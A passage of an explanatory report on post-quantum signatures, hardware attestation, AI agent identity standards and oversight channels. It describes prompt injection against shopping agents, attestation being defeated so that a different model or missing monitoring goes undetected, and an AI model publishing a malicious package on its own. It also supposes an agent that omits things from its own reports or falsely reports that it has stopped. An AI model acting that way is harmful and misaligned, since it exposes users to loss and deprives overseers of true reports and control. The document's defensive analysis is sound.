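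Withholding the method seems right for now. Withholding the names of the algorithms and a rough estimate of the resources an attack needs is harder to justify, because system owners need both to decide what to replace first. Naming an algorithm would give attackers a hint, but the NSA's guidance and public guesses have already done so. CIRG's members recently had two weeks to review the lattice results before publication. A similar panel could check the secret findings, publish the affected algorithms and key sizes, and agree on a date for releasing the rest.

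CIRG also asks AI companies to share which attacks they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Publishing failed attacks carries little risk and would help people choose a replacement, because a method that has survived a billion-token search by a strong model deserves more confidence than an untested one.

### Fitting larger signatures into a web connection

Post-quantum signatures are much larger than the ones they replace. The sizes below leave out small formatting overheads.

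| Method | What it depends on | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | Elliptic curves | 64 | 64 |
| RSA, 2,048-bit | Splitting a number into primes | 256 | 256 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Structured lattices | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | Structured lattices | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | Structured lattices | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash functions | 32 | 7,856 |

A typical web connection carries five signatures and two public keys. The website's certificate and the CA certificate above it each contain a key and a signature. Two transparency logs add a signature each, and the website adds the fifth to prove that it has its private key. With P-256 throughout, these take up 5 × 64 + 2 × 64 = 448 bytes. With ML-DSA-44, they take up 5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 14,724 bytes, about 33 times as much.

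A web server commonly sends about 14,600 bytes before it waits for the visitor's computer to reply. The ML-DSA-44 data alone would exceed that, so many connections would need an extra round trip. CIRG advises choosing the highest security level an application can support, but ML-DSA-87 would raise the total to 28,319 bytes.

Merkle Tree Certificates, a design that Cloudflare and Chrome have begun to test, avoid most of this by using the kind of hash tree that transparency logs use. The CA puts a large batch of certificates into a tree and signs only the top hash. The browser receives recent top hashes in the background, before it visits any site. When the browser connects to a site, the site sends its public key and the few hashes that prove its certificate is in the tree.

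Proving that a certificate is in a tree of about a million takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Adding one ML-DSA-44 public key (1,312 bytes) and the website's own signature (2,420 bytes) brings the total to 4,372 bytes, less than a third of the conventional total. Logging also becomes part of issuing a certificate, because a certificate outside the tree has no valid proof.

The design works best for browsers that update often. A browser without the latest top hash needs a larger certificate with the signatures included, and a device that rarely goes online would need one most of the time. Visitors also depend more on the browser's maker, which delivers the top hashes as well as the root store.

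### Hybrids and the date old signatures stop working

A hybrid scheme signs the same message with two methods and requires both signatures to be valid. CIRG encourages hybrids that use different kinds of mathematics, because a forger would then have to break both. A P-256 signature adds only 64 bytes, or about 3%, to an ML-DSA-44 signature. It would protect against an unexpected failure of ML-DSA, but only while P-256 remains sound. Combining ML-DSA with SLH-DSA would be sturdier but would take more than 10,000 bytes per signature.

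Hybrids also need more code, and mistakes in that code can undo the benefit. The most dangerous mistake would be accepting a message when either signature is valid, because a forger would then need to break only the weaker method.

The same problem affects the whole migration. Suppose a bank gets an ML-DSA certificate, but its customers' browsers still accept P-256 certificates. Anyone who can forge a P-256 signature can still present a false P-256 certificate for the bank, despite its new one. Customers are protected only when their browsers reject P-256 certificates. Flame's forged Microsoft signature worked because Windows still accepted a hash function that researchers had broken years before.

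Encryption is easier to upgrade, because a connection benefits as soon as both ends use the new method. Martin reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare. Signatures are further behind, according to a study by the nonprofit research organisation MITRE, described in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026).

Until now, it made sense to upgrade encryption before signatures, because spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once they have a quantum computer. Nobody can forge a signature until the means exist. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 sets deadlines of 2030 for encryption keys and 2031 for signatures on the most important federal systems, and 2035 for the whole migration. If the secret weaknesses can be exploited with ordinary computers, forgery may become possible much sooner than expected when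 those deadlines were set. Soghoian reports that NIST will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older methods.

### Roots, old software and firmware

Root keys are slow to replace because they have to reach every device before anyone can rely on them. Chrome can add a root within a day, but a television or payment terminal may keep the list of roots it had when it left the factory. Certificate authorities usually get these devices to accept a new root by having an old root sign it. This doesn't protect against forgery, because a device that accepts a post-quantum root only through an RSA root's signature still relies on RSA.

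Installed software has a similar problem with dates. The time stamp that keeps an old program's signature valid is itself a signature, so anyone who could forge it could make new malware look old. Publishers who want their old programs to remain trustworthy need to add post-quantum time stamps while the existing ones are still reliable.

Firmware, the built-in software that starts a device, is the hardest case. Many devices check it with a key and an algorithm that the manufacturer fixed in the chip, so no software update can replace them. If an attacker could forge the manufacturer's signature, these devices would accept malicious firmware. Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems* reprints the NSA's warning that such devices may need costly hardware replacement.

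The NSA advises buyers to prioritize post-quantum firmware signatures when choosing equipment, and to check that the equipment has enough memory and processing power for later changes of algorithm. A deadline in the agency's post-quantum requirements falls on 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

Hash-based signatures suit firmware well. They don't depend on lattices or elliptic curves, and a device checks its firmware only occasionally, so a signature of several thousand bytes matters much less than on a website. With some hash-based methods, however, the manufacturer must keep an exact record of which one-time keys it has used, because using one twice can make forgery possible. SLH-DSA doesn't require this record, but its signatures are larger. That is probably a good trade-off for a device that has to last 20 years.

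## Do keys and proofs held in hardware hold up better?

Many owners keep their most important keys in special hardware. Certificate authorities (CAs) and software publishers sign with it, employees log in with it, and servers use it to check their own firmware. The hardware is good at stopping an intruder from copying a key over a network, but much worse at ensuring that the key signs only what its owner intended. Some devices have also failed against people who had physical possession of them.

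### What each kind of hardware guarantees

Programs on a server can send data to a connected hardware security module (HSM) and get signatures back, but they can't read the private key inside it. The owner can therefore be fairly sure how many copies of the key exist, which is never possible with a key stored in an ordinary file.

A security key does the same for one person's logins. It also requires a touch, so a remote intruder can't use it without the owner's help. But most keys have no screen, so the owner can't see on the device which login the touch approves.

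Secure boot checks the signature on each piece of software that starts a computer. A small program fixed in the chip checks the firmware, the firmware checks the program that loads the operating system, and that program checks the operating system. The computer refuses to run software that no approved publisher has signed. It will still run an old signed version with a known flaw unless someone has banned that version.

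Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which software a machine started with:

1. As the machine starts, its security hardware hashes each piece of software before running it.
2. The person checking sends a random value, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the hashes, its own firmware version and the random value, with a key unique to that chip.
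4. The person checks the signature through a chain of certificates that ends at the chip maker's root, and compares the hashes with the expected ones.
5. If everything matches, the person sends the machine confidential data or keys.

On servers, attestation usually goes with a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the processor encrypts. The environment is supposed to keep data private even from an administrator who controls all the other software on the machine. On laptops, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), either a separate chip or part of the processor's firmware, stores keys and signs the attestation reports.

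### The module signs whatever it receives

None of this hardware can detect whether the connected machine is acting for its owner. DigiNotar's intruder didn't need to copy a key, because the company's modules signed what its servers sent them. Malware on a laptop can wait for the owner to touch a security key and use that touch to approve a different login. Similarly, if an intruder exploits a flaw in an approved program that is already running, the next attestation report still shows the expected hashes.

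Keeping a key in hardware makes recovery easier. An intruder can no longer sign anything once the owner has removed them from the server, whereas a thief who copied a key file can keep signing until everyone stops accepting the key. Signatures the intruder already obtained remain valid, though, so the owner has to find them. Some modules help by keeping a record of their signatures that the server can't alter. DigiNotar's investigators had to work from logs the intruder had tampered with. With a reliable count, they would at least have known how many false certificates were still missing.

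### Which failures needed physical access?

The documented failures can be divided by whether they required physical access, because an attacker who works only through networks can't open a case or borrow a security key.

| Failure | Physical access needed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Weak keys from Infineon chips (2017) | No | New keys of a different type |
| PKfail, test keys in real products (2024) | No | Firmware updates |
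| Flaws in the TPM reference code (2026) | No | Firmware updates |
| Forged reports from AMD's Milan servers (2026) | No | AMD plans nothing beyond a 2021 fix |
| Diverted attested connections (2026) | No | Work on the standard continues |
| EUCLEAK, copied security keys (2024) | Yes | New devices only |
| TEE.fail, forged server reports (2025) | Yes | Checks on where the server is |
| Bypassed PIN limits on laptops (2026) | Yes | Firmware for some, new hardware for others |

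### Weak keys and test keys

On 30 August 2017, researchers told Estonia that the Infineon chips in its identity cards generated weak RSA keys. Someone could in principle have calculated a card's private key from its public key, without touching the card, and then signed documents as the cardholder. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017) reported almost 750,000 affected cards and no evidence of misuse. As a stopgap, the authority restricted access to its database of public keys, which are normally safe to publish.

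About nine weeks later, Estonia blocked the certificates of 760,000 cards until their owners renewed them, SC Media reported. Owners could do this from home with a card reader. The replacement keys used elliptic curves, which the cards already supported. The authority's later review, *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), concludes that the country would have fared much worse if the cards had contained only one cryptographic library. Nearly 5,000 services relied on the cards, and most could no longer fall back on paper. The review puts the worldwide total of affected chips at a billion or more, including some in passports and laptops. It also notes that Estonia learned of the flaw from the researchers, not from the vendors as it had expected.

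PKfail was a failure of procedure. The platform key sits at the top of secure boot on most PCs, and anyone who has its private half can change which software the computer accepts. Each manufacturer should generate its own platform key in a hardware security module (HSM). Some instead shipped products with the test keys that firmware suppliers provide for development. Many of the test keys' certificates contained the words "DO NOT TRUST", but according to CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), no automatic check looked for such a label.

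Binarly, the security company that found the problem, let people upload firmware for testing. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports test keys in 791 of 10,095 firmware images (7.8%), some from cash machines, medical devices and voting machines. Pagani's figure of 8.5% seems to come from dividing by the 9,304 safe images rather than the total. People who suspected a problem were probably more likely to upload, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for all computers. The most common key, found in 230 of the images, had already leaked on GitHub, so secure boot gave the machines that used it little protection against an intruder who controlled the operating system.

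### Reports that software alone could falsify

In August 2026 the Trusted Computing Group, which writes the TPM standard, disclosed two flaws in the reference code that manufacturers adapt for their own products. One of them affected every revision up to 2025, according to the group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026). An intruder with administrator rights could have obtained credentials for a false key and used it to sign false attestations. AMD began sending fixes to computer makers in May, according to its *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata*, but owners still have to install the update from their computer's maker.

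Server processors have had similar flaws. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes one that let an administrator interfere with a customer's protected area. AMD released the first fixes in November 2025 and disclosed the flaw in April 2026. Because attestation reports include the firmware version, customers can refuse to send data to a server that lacks the fix.

That remedy fails if someone can forge the version number. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, did this on Milan, AMD's first generation of servers with this kind of protection. Using only software, they extracted the secret from which a Milan processor derives its attestation keys, and could then sign a valid report for any firmware version. AMD replied that no action was needed because the attack starts from an older flaw. According to AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, firmware released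 in 2021 had already fixed that flaw.

AMD's answer would satisfy a customer who trusts the server's operator to keep the firmware current. But AMD had promised that attestation would expose an operator who went back to an old version, and Shen and Qin showed that it doesn't reliably do so on these processors. Anyone who doesn't trust the operator should probably stop accepting reports from Milan servers.

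A genuine report can also mislead the person who relies on it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, showing that a customer could verify a legitimate server and then unknowingly send the data to a different, compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected products included the system that processes WhatsApp messages for Meta's AI features. Sardar (2026) notes that the flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and can be exploited without physical access.

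### Failures with the device in hand

EUCLEAK allowed someone with expensive equipment and considerable skill to copy the private keys from a security key they had borrowed for a few minutes. The fault was again in Infineon's code. NinjaLab, the company that discovered it, says it went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 security evaluations at the highest level.

The best-known affected products were YubiKeys, though Yubico's small HSM was affected too. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) explains that devices shipped since May 2024 use the company's own code. Older ones can't receive the fix, because Yubico blocks firmware updates to prevent anyone from using one to introduce a new flaw. Yubico did not offer free replacements and advised customers to cancel lost keys promptly. NinjaLab agreed that using an affected key was still safer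 than using none, which seems right because far more people encounter fake login pages than thieves with laboratory equipment.

A laptop's TPM limits how often someone can guess the owner's PIN. In November 2026 researchers showed that someone with the machine could get around this limit on AMD and some Intel PCs, as The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026) reports. Ferreira (2026), in *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs*, writes that trying every six-digit PIN now takes 20 days instead of 19 years. That is one guess every 1.7 seconds instead of every ten minutes. Each extra digit multiplies the time by ten, so trying every eight-digit PIN at the same speed would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. A longer PIN is a cheap precaution on machines that would otherwise need new hardware.

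The most damaging attack on attestation was *TEE.fail*, in which Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) fitted a device costing less than $1,000 to servers with current Intel and AMD processors. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine and could then sign reports for software running without protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for graphics processors by presenting a report from a different computer.

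The weakness is in how these processors encrypt memory, and Intel has indicated that no update can change it. Its older consumer chips had stronger encryption, but only for 512 megabytes of memory, and the server design gave up some of that strength to cover a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also states that a fix requires new hardware. Another attack of this kind, DDRop, followed in September 2026 and again affected Intel and AMD servers, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

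### The key ceremony for the internet's root

People can make some of the judgments an HSM can't. The best-known example is the root key of DNS, the internet's directory of names. Computers that check DNS signatures have the public half of this key built in, and they follow a chain of signatures from it to a domain such as .org and then to a particular site.

ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the private half of the root key in HSMs that are never connected to a network, at two guarded sites in California and Virginia. About four times a year, people gather at one of the sites for a key ceremony to sign the working keys for a coming quarter with the root key. Verisign, the company that maintains the top level of the directory, uses those working keys for daily signing.

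ICANN's staff run the ceremony and open the safes, and one of them acts as a witness, but they can't use the key by themselves. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet's technical community, and every volunteer has the physical key to a box containing a smartcard. The module needs at least three of the seven cards to work. A separate group of seven people holds the cards for restoring the root key from a backup, which takes five cards.

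The administrator leads everyone through a published script, and the witness initials each step and records its time. ICANN streams the event live and later publishes the video and logs. Before the module signs anything, the participants compare the hash of Verisign's request with the hash Verisign confirms separately. People therefore check what the module is about to sign, which addresses the limit that all signing hardware has.

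An intruder who controlled every networked computer at ICANN still couldn't make the module sign. The intruder would have to corrupt the request at Verisign before anyone computes the hash, tamper with the ceremony's own equipment, or win over enough people. If each of the seven volunteers independently had a 5% chance of being bribed or deceived, the chance that at least three of them were would be about 0.4%. But if one convincing story could deceive all seven, those chances wouldn't be independent, and the quorum would add very little protection. This is a good reason to choose people from different countries and employers and have them meet in person.

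Key ceremonies are inconvenient. A faulty safe lock delayed one in February 2020. That April, when the pandemic prevented travel, some volunteers had to send their box keys to ICANN's staff, who signed enough working keys for nine months. A ceremony is practical for a key that people use a few times a year, such as a CA's root, but not for one that an identity provider uses to sign thousands of tokens a minute.

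### Could attestation prove what an AI system is running?

Suppose an AI company tells a regulator that it runs only a model that has passed certain tests, and that monitoring software records what the model does. With attestation, the regulator would not have to take the company's word for it. The attestation reports would contain hashes of the model and the monitoring software, and a chip maker with no stake in the result would vouch for the key that signs the reports. The regulator could repeat the check every hour without visiting the company or seeing the model. No other method provides this much evidence with so little effort.

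The objection is that the company owns the machines. Chuang and colleagues got a chatbot program to pass Nvidia's attestation while it ran unprotected. Intel and AMD treat physical attacks like this one as out of scope because they assume that whoever runs the data centre will guard it. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also treats another physical attack as out of scope, although AMD issued extra safeguards against that one. The assumption is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company, but a regulator can't make it, because the company guarding the data centre is the one being examined.

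Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check whether a server is in a secure cloud data centre, or accept only specific processors known to be in safe places. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres resist these attacks better. This would help a regulator only if someone independent of the AI company confirmed the location and controlled who could open the machines.

The objection carries much less weight when the threat is an AI agent or an outside intruder, because neither can attach a device to a server without persuading a technician to do it. Flaws that software alone can exploit are the greater danger here, because agents have already become administrators of real servers. Anyone who relies on attestation against agents or intruders should require current firmware and reject processors whose reports software can forge.

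Even a perfect report covers only the machine that sent it. A company could run an approved model on one server and a different model on another that sends no reports, so the regulator would also need a reliable count of the company's machines.

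## How should an AI agent prove what it is and on whose behalf it acts?

An attestation report can show which software a server is running, but a shop that receives an order from an AI agent also needs to know which agent sent the order, who authorized the agent and how much it may spend. Most agents can't prove this yet, because they log in with credentials designed for people or ordinary programs.

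### Why agents are hard to identify

Agents often use a person's credentials. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives the example of an agent that opens a company's customer database with an employee's access token. If a malicious web page tricks the agent into exporting the customer list, the log records an ordinary export by that employee. An employee who stole the list could also blame the agent, and the log would not show which of them exported it.

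Other agents share credentials, as OpenAI's test agents did. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs. Only 21.9% treat each agent as a separate identity.

Giving every agent its own account would help, but what counts as one agent is less clear than what counts as one person. An operator can run thousands of copies of a model at once. The same model behaves differently under different instructions, and an agent can gain new abilities while it runs. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that is certified to write and test code and then installs a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its certificate remains valid, although nobody considered web access when issuing it.

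Agents also start other agents. At a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, one speaker pointed out that these sub-agents use the credentials of the agent that started them, so an outside service can't tell the agents apart.

### Four things a credential might prove

A service may need to answer four questions about an agent, using different tools for each. Otsuka and colleagues draw similar distinctions between a model, an agent configured with particular instructions and tools, a running program, and the authority a person has delegated.

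1. **Which running program is this?** SPIFFE, a widely used standard for identifying programs, answers this well. A service on the company's network checks properties of the program, such as where it is running, and issues a short-lived credential in a name like spiffe://company.example/shopping-agent. With most types of SPIFFE credential, the program must also prove that it has a matching private key. But the name can stay the same when the operator changes the model inside the program.
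2. **Which model and instructions does it use?** Attestation can answer this if the report includes hashes of the model, its tools and its standing instructions. The hashes show that nobody has changed these since someone approved them. They don't cover the web pages and messages that the agent reads while it works.
3. **Who delegated authority to it?** OAuth, the framework that lets an app read someone's calendar without knowing their password, can put both the person and the agent in one token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, recommends this in place of impersonation. The idea is not new, since the relevant OAuth standard dates from January 2020.
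4. **What does that authority allow?** An OAuth token can list permissions, but the service has to understand and enforce them. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth works well when a person delegates to one agent and has no adequate way to follow authority through a chain of several.

Even the field that names the agent varies between proposals. The OpenID Foundation's white paper uses "act" or "azp". *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the leading IETF draft, uses "client_id". A service that checks only one of these fields could miss the agent.

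### A hundred dollars at one shop for an hour

Suppose Maria wants an agent to buy office supplies, spending up to $100 at shop.example between 2:00 and 3:00. She could give the agent her card number and tell it not to spend more than $100. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) notes that the limit would then depend on the model following instructions and resisting manipulation. The paper recommends keeping the card with the service and enforcing the limit there.

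Maria therefore logs in to her payment provider with a passkey and approves the limit on the provider's own page. The provider signs a permission that works only with the first agent's key. At 2:20 the first agent asks a second agent to choose and buy a printer cartridge for up to $40. The provider then signs a narrower permission for the second agent.

| | First agent's permission | Second agent's permission |
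|---|---|---|
| On behalf of | Maria | Maria |
| Usable by | First agent's key | Second agent's key |
| Delegated by | Maria | First agent |
| Valid at | shop.example | shop.example |
| Limit | $100 in total | $40, counted towards the same $100 |
| Ends at | 3:00 | 3:00 |
| Can be passed on | Once | No |

When the second agent places an order, the shop checks the provider's signatures and makes the agent prove that it has the right key. It checks that the permission is for this shop, has not expired and has not been revoked. It also checks that the second agent's permission is no broader than the first's. *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026) makes it a central rule that authority may shrink with each delegation but never grow. If someone revokes the first agent's certificate, the second agent's must stop working too.

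This rule alone doesn't keep total spending within Maria's $100 limit. The first agent could give three others a $100 limit each, none larger than its own, and the four could spend $400. The shop or the payment provider therefore has to keep a single running total of all spending under Maria's approval.

If two agents each order $60 worth of goods at the same moment, both orders may also pass a check against the $100 still available. *Provable Authority* (2026) deals with this by reserving the money before issuing a credential that works for one purchase. Reserving the first $60 leaves only $40, so the other order fails.

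It is safer to separate the agent's identity, which can be renewed, from Maria's permission, which ends at 3:00, as Kasselman and colleagues do. Sharif's agent certificates last an hour by default, but the agent should automatically renew them halfway through. If the certificate allowed $100 per hour, an agent that kept renewing it could spend $2,400 in a day. Sharif's list of things that may not grow with delegation also leaves out the expiry time.

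They also cover the shop's own systems, where separate programs may handle stock, payment and delivery. If these programs pass the agent's token to one another, a thief who finds that token in a log may be able to place another order. The shop can instead exchange the agent's token for a transaction token, which is valid only for one order at one price.

If the cartridge costs $45, the provider can refuse or ask Maria for approval on her phone. Kasselman and colleagues argue that a click in the agent's own window is not enough, because the provider has no proof that Maria made it. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people can keep up with approval requests from fast-moving agents, so it helps to set sensible limits at the start.

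The shop doesn't need to know everything about Maria or her agent. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what identifying agents means for the people behind them. Zhou's partial answer is a type of signature that lets an agent prove it has a required ability without revealing its full list of tools.

### Which of these proposals are standards?

OAuth is an IETF standard and many companies already use SPIFFE, but none of the IETF proposals written specifically for agents has become a standard.

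The most developed proposal is a draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including OpenAI, Okta and Amazon's cloud business. It combines existing tools instead of inventing new ones. One of its rules is that the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials. The surrounding program holds them, so a malicious web page can't trick the model into revealing them.

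By September 2026 an IETF working group had adopted the draft, and the group's own version had replaced Kasselman and colleagues' original. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved it. The IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting, records that one supporter thought the draft read like a "shopping list of standards" and didn't make clear how the work was divided between OAuth and the workload tools. In July another participant opposed adoption because the draft confused its definitions.

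Sharif's proposal is an individual draft, which anyone can submit and which has no formal standing. It was due to expire on 10 October 2026 unless renewed. It would add transparency logs for agent certificates, which would help companies discover agents that someone had registered in their name without permission.

Sharif also wants each certificate to include a trust score from 0 to 100, which is harder to justify. The score rises when services report good behaviour and falls when they report nothing. At a typical rate of two points an hour, an agent with a score of 80 drops to 60 after ten idle hours, although it has done nothing wrong. A dishonest agent could build a good score with small purchases before attempting a large fraud. The draft limits how much any one service can change the score, which guards against false reports but doesn't stop an agent from using a genuine good record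 to commit fraud.

Two other individual drafts address narrower problems. *Workload Authorization Grant*, by Carleton (2026) of Anthropic, applies the Kasselman framework to platforms that host many agents and gives each agent an identifier that the platform never reuses. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) calls for audit records that connect an agent's actions to the person's original request, because existing records often omit who delegated what.

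The paper by South and colleagues proposes extending OAuth and its login layer, OpenID Connect, so that a service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent represents and what that person has allowed. The agent's credential could also describe its limitations. In one hypothetical example, a medical portal gives a text-only agent a doctor's full access, and the agent makes a diagnosis without the specialist's video. If the credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

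NIST is at an earlier stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on NIST's blog in October. Payment companies are working separately from NIST. *Provable Authority* describes a Google protocol that ties the user's signed approval to the contents of a transaction, and a Visa protocol that identifies agents to shops.

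### What identity checks stopped in tests

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) reports the most detailed test. In its design, each organisation runs its own certificate authority (CA) for agents and exchanges public keys with its partners. Each CA can certify only its own organisation's agents, whereas a web CA can ordinarily certify any site. A checkpoint outside the model examines the agent's key, certificate, model, tools and instructions, then checks each attempt to read or change a database.

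The researchers simulated a group of organisations and tried 14 kinds of attack on agents running five different models. They planned 75 trials of each attack, using five wordings. The table gives the share of trials in which the attack failed.

| Attack | No checks | All checks |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate from an unrecognised authority | 53% | 100% |
| Different model secretly swapped in | 0% | 100% |
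| Agent's standing instructions altered | 27% | 100% |
| Completed transaction submitted again | 15% | 75% |
| Order to change another organisation's records | 15% | 71% |
| Malicious instructions hidden in data | 51% | 52% |
| Private data combined from two offices | 31% | 32% |

Across all 14 attacks, the average rose from 43% to 84%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before (92% compared with 91%). The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, which is negligible compared with a model's response time of a second or more.

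The average overstates the protection against an attacker who can choose a method, because such an attacker would hide instructions in data, where the checks made no difference. The choice of model mattered far more there. Two models never resisted the hidden instructions, while another resisted them 93% of the time. Most of the five models were small and older, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

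The experiment also ran as a single program on trusted machines. The released software relies on the agent's host to report which model is running, so an intruder who controls the host can send a false report. For each of three attacks, including the altered instructions, the researchers measured only two results, one without checks and one at the step that stops the attack, and inferred the others.

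Zhou tested a certificate that contains a hash of the agent's tools. If the agent adds a tool, such as a web browser, the hash no longer matches and the service refuses access. A check takes about 97 microseconds, and the system detected all seven attack scenarios in end-to-end tests with no false alarms. These results are encouraging, but the system's designer chose the scenarios, so they can't show how the system would handle an unfamiliar attack.

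Zhou also suggests checking which model an agent used by rerunning some of its recorded requests. If an operator secretly used a cheaper model for some requests, and 3% of all requests would fail a rerun, the chance that 100 randomly chosen requests all pass would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. If all 100 pass, that is good evidence that fewer than 3% of all requests would fail. The method needs a model that gives nearly the same answer each time, and Zhou found that the least consistent of nine models varied 5.8 times as much as the most consistent.

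### When a genuine agent does the wrong thing

Suppose a product page at Maria's shop contains hidden text that gets the second agent to buy a $40 gift card and send the code to a stranger. Every check passes, because the agent has the right key, its model and standing instructions are unchanged, and its permission covers the shop and the amount. Keeping the credentials away from the model doesn't help, because the model can still send a purchase request to the program that holds them.

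Sharif explicitly leaves such flaws in the model out of scope. Otsuka and colleagues add that a model can respond differently to the same input, so even a perfect record of what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. An agent can also do harm without being tricked. Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package from a PyPI account it had opened itself, and a certificate in the model's name would also have been genuine.

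A credential that names both Maria and the agent would at least show that she didn't buy the gift card herself. The $40 limit would protect her more, because it caps the loss no matter what led the agent to make the purchase.

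## What would an oversight channel need to stay trustworthy?

When an agent with genuine credentials does the wrong thing, someone has to find out and stop it. An oversight channel carries reports of what an AI system has done, approvals of its proposed actions, and orders to stop. In February 2016, Bangladesh's central bank lost $81 million after its own equivalents of all three failed within a few days.

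### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

Bangladesh Bank kept a dollar account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sent it payment orders through Swift, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers. On 4 February, thieves who had broken into Bangladesh Bank's computers ordered 35 transfers worth $951 million. According to a 2018 criminal complaint from the US Justice Department, the orders were authentic Swift messages from the bank's own system, but nobody at the bank had authorised them. Swift's authentication established which system had sent an order, and the New York Fed treated that as the bank's approval.

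The bank's system kept two records of each message, a printed or PDF confirmation and a database entry, which should have alerted the bank to the theft. But both records were kept on the same system, and the thieves controlled it. According to the Justice Department, their malware interfered with both kinds of record at the banks they robbed.

Das and Spicer, who investigated the theft for Reuters, found that the Fed rejected the first 35 orders because of their format. The thieves corrected and resent them, and five went through automatically, totaling $101 million. Fed staff then became suspicious and sent a Swift message to ask about 12 of the orders. It was nearly 4 a.m. on Friday in Dhaka, where the weekend had begun, and the malware kept the message from getting through.

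Later that morning Jubair Bin-Huda, the official on duty, found that no confirmations had printed, asked colleagues to fix the printer and went home. Bank staff first saw the false orders at about 12:30 p.m. on Saturday and tried to stop the payments with three e-mails, several phone calls and a fax. The Fed monitored these channels only on weekdays. It received a stop request by Swift early on Monday, but by then most of the money was out of reach. The $20 million sent to Sri Lanka came back because the order contained a spelling mistake, but most of the $81 million sent to the Philippines never did.

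The other $850 million stayed in the account largely by luck. Some orders named a bank branch with the word "Jupiter" in its address. Jupiter was also the name of a shipping company under US sanctions, so the Fed examined the orders more closely.

### What each message has to prove

The three kinds of message need different authentication.

| Message | What the recipient must be able to check | What failed at Bangladesh Bank |
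|---|---|---|
| Report | Who wrote it, that nobody has changed it and that none is missing | Malware suppressed the confirmations |
| Approval | Who gave it, for exactly which action, and that it is recent and unused | An order from the bank's system counted as the bank's consent |
| Stop order | That the sender may give it, and that it took effect | Nobody was there to receive it |

A signature on a report shows who wrote it and that it hasn't been altered, but it can't show that another report never arrived. The sender should therefore number the reports and send one at fixed intervals, even when nothing has happened, so that a gap is a warning. The reports should come from the software that controls the agent's access to other systems, because an agent that writes its own reports can leave things out.

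An approval has to be tied to one action. Otherwise an agent could ask permission to delete a test file and use the approval to delete a customer database. Each approval also has to expire and work only once, or an intruder could reuse yesterday's approval.

For a stop order, speed matters more than perfect proof that it is authentic. In most work, obeying a false stop order causes an interruption, while rejecting a real one lets the harm continue. It makes sense to let any one of several people stop the system and to require two of them to restart it. Confirmation that the agent has stopped should come from the servers that now refuse its credentials, since a faulty or dishonest agent could report that it had stopped and carry on.

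### Two checks with a shared weakness

Adding a second check can compensate for an unreliable one, but it helps less if both fail for the same reasons.

Suppose each of two checks misses 1% of harmful actions. If the misses are independent, the probability that both miss the same action is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000 harmful actions.

If two checks each miss 1% of cases and their misses are independent, both fail in 1 case in 10,000. If a tenth of each check's misses instead have a shared cause, such as a login server that both rely on, that cause alone makes both fail in 10 cases in 10,000. The remaining misses, 0.9% for each check, coincide by chance in about 0.8 cases in 10,000 (0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081). Both checks therefore fail in about 11 cases in 10,000, roughly eleven times the rate for independent checks.

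Adding a third check that relies on the same server would only lower the figure from 10.8 to about 10, whereas removing half of the shared causes would lower it to about 6.

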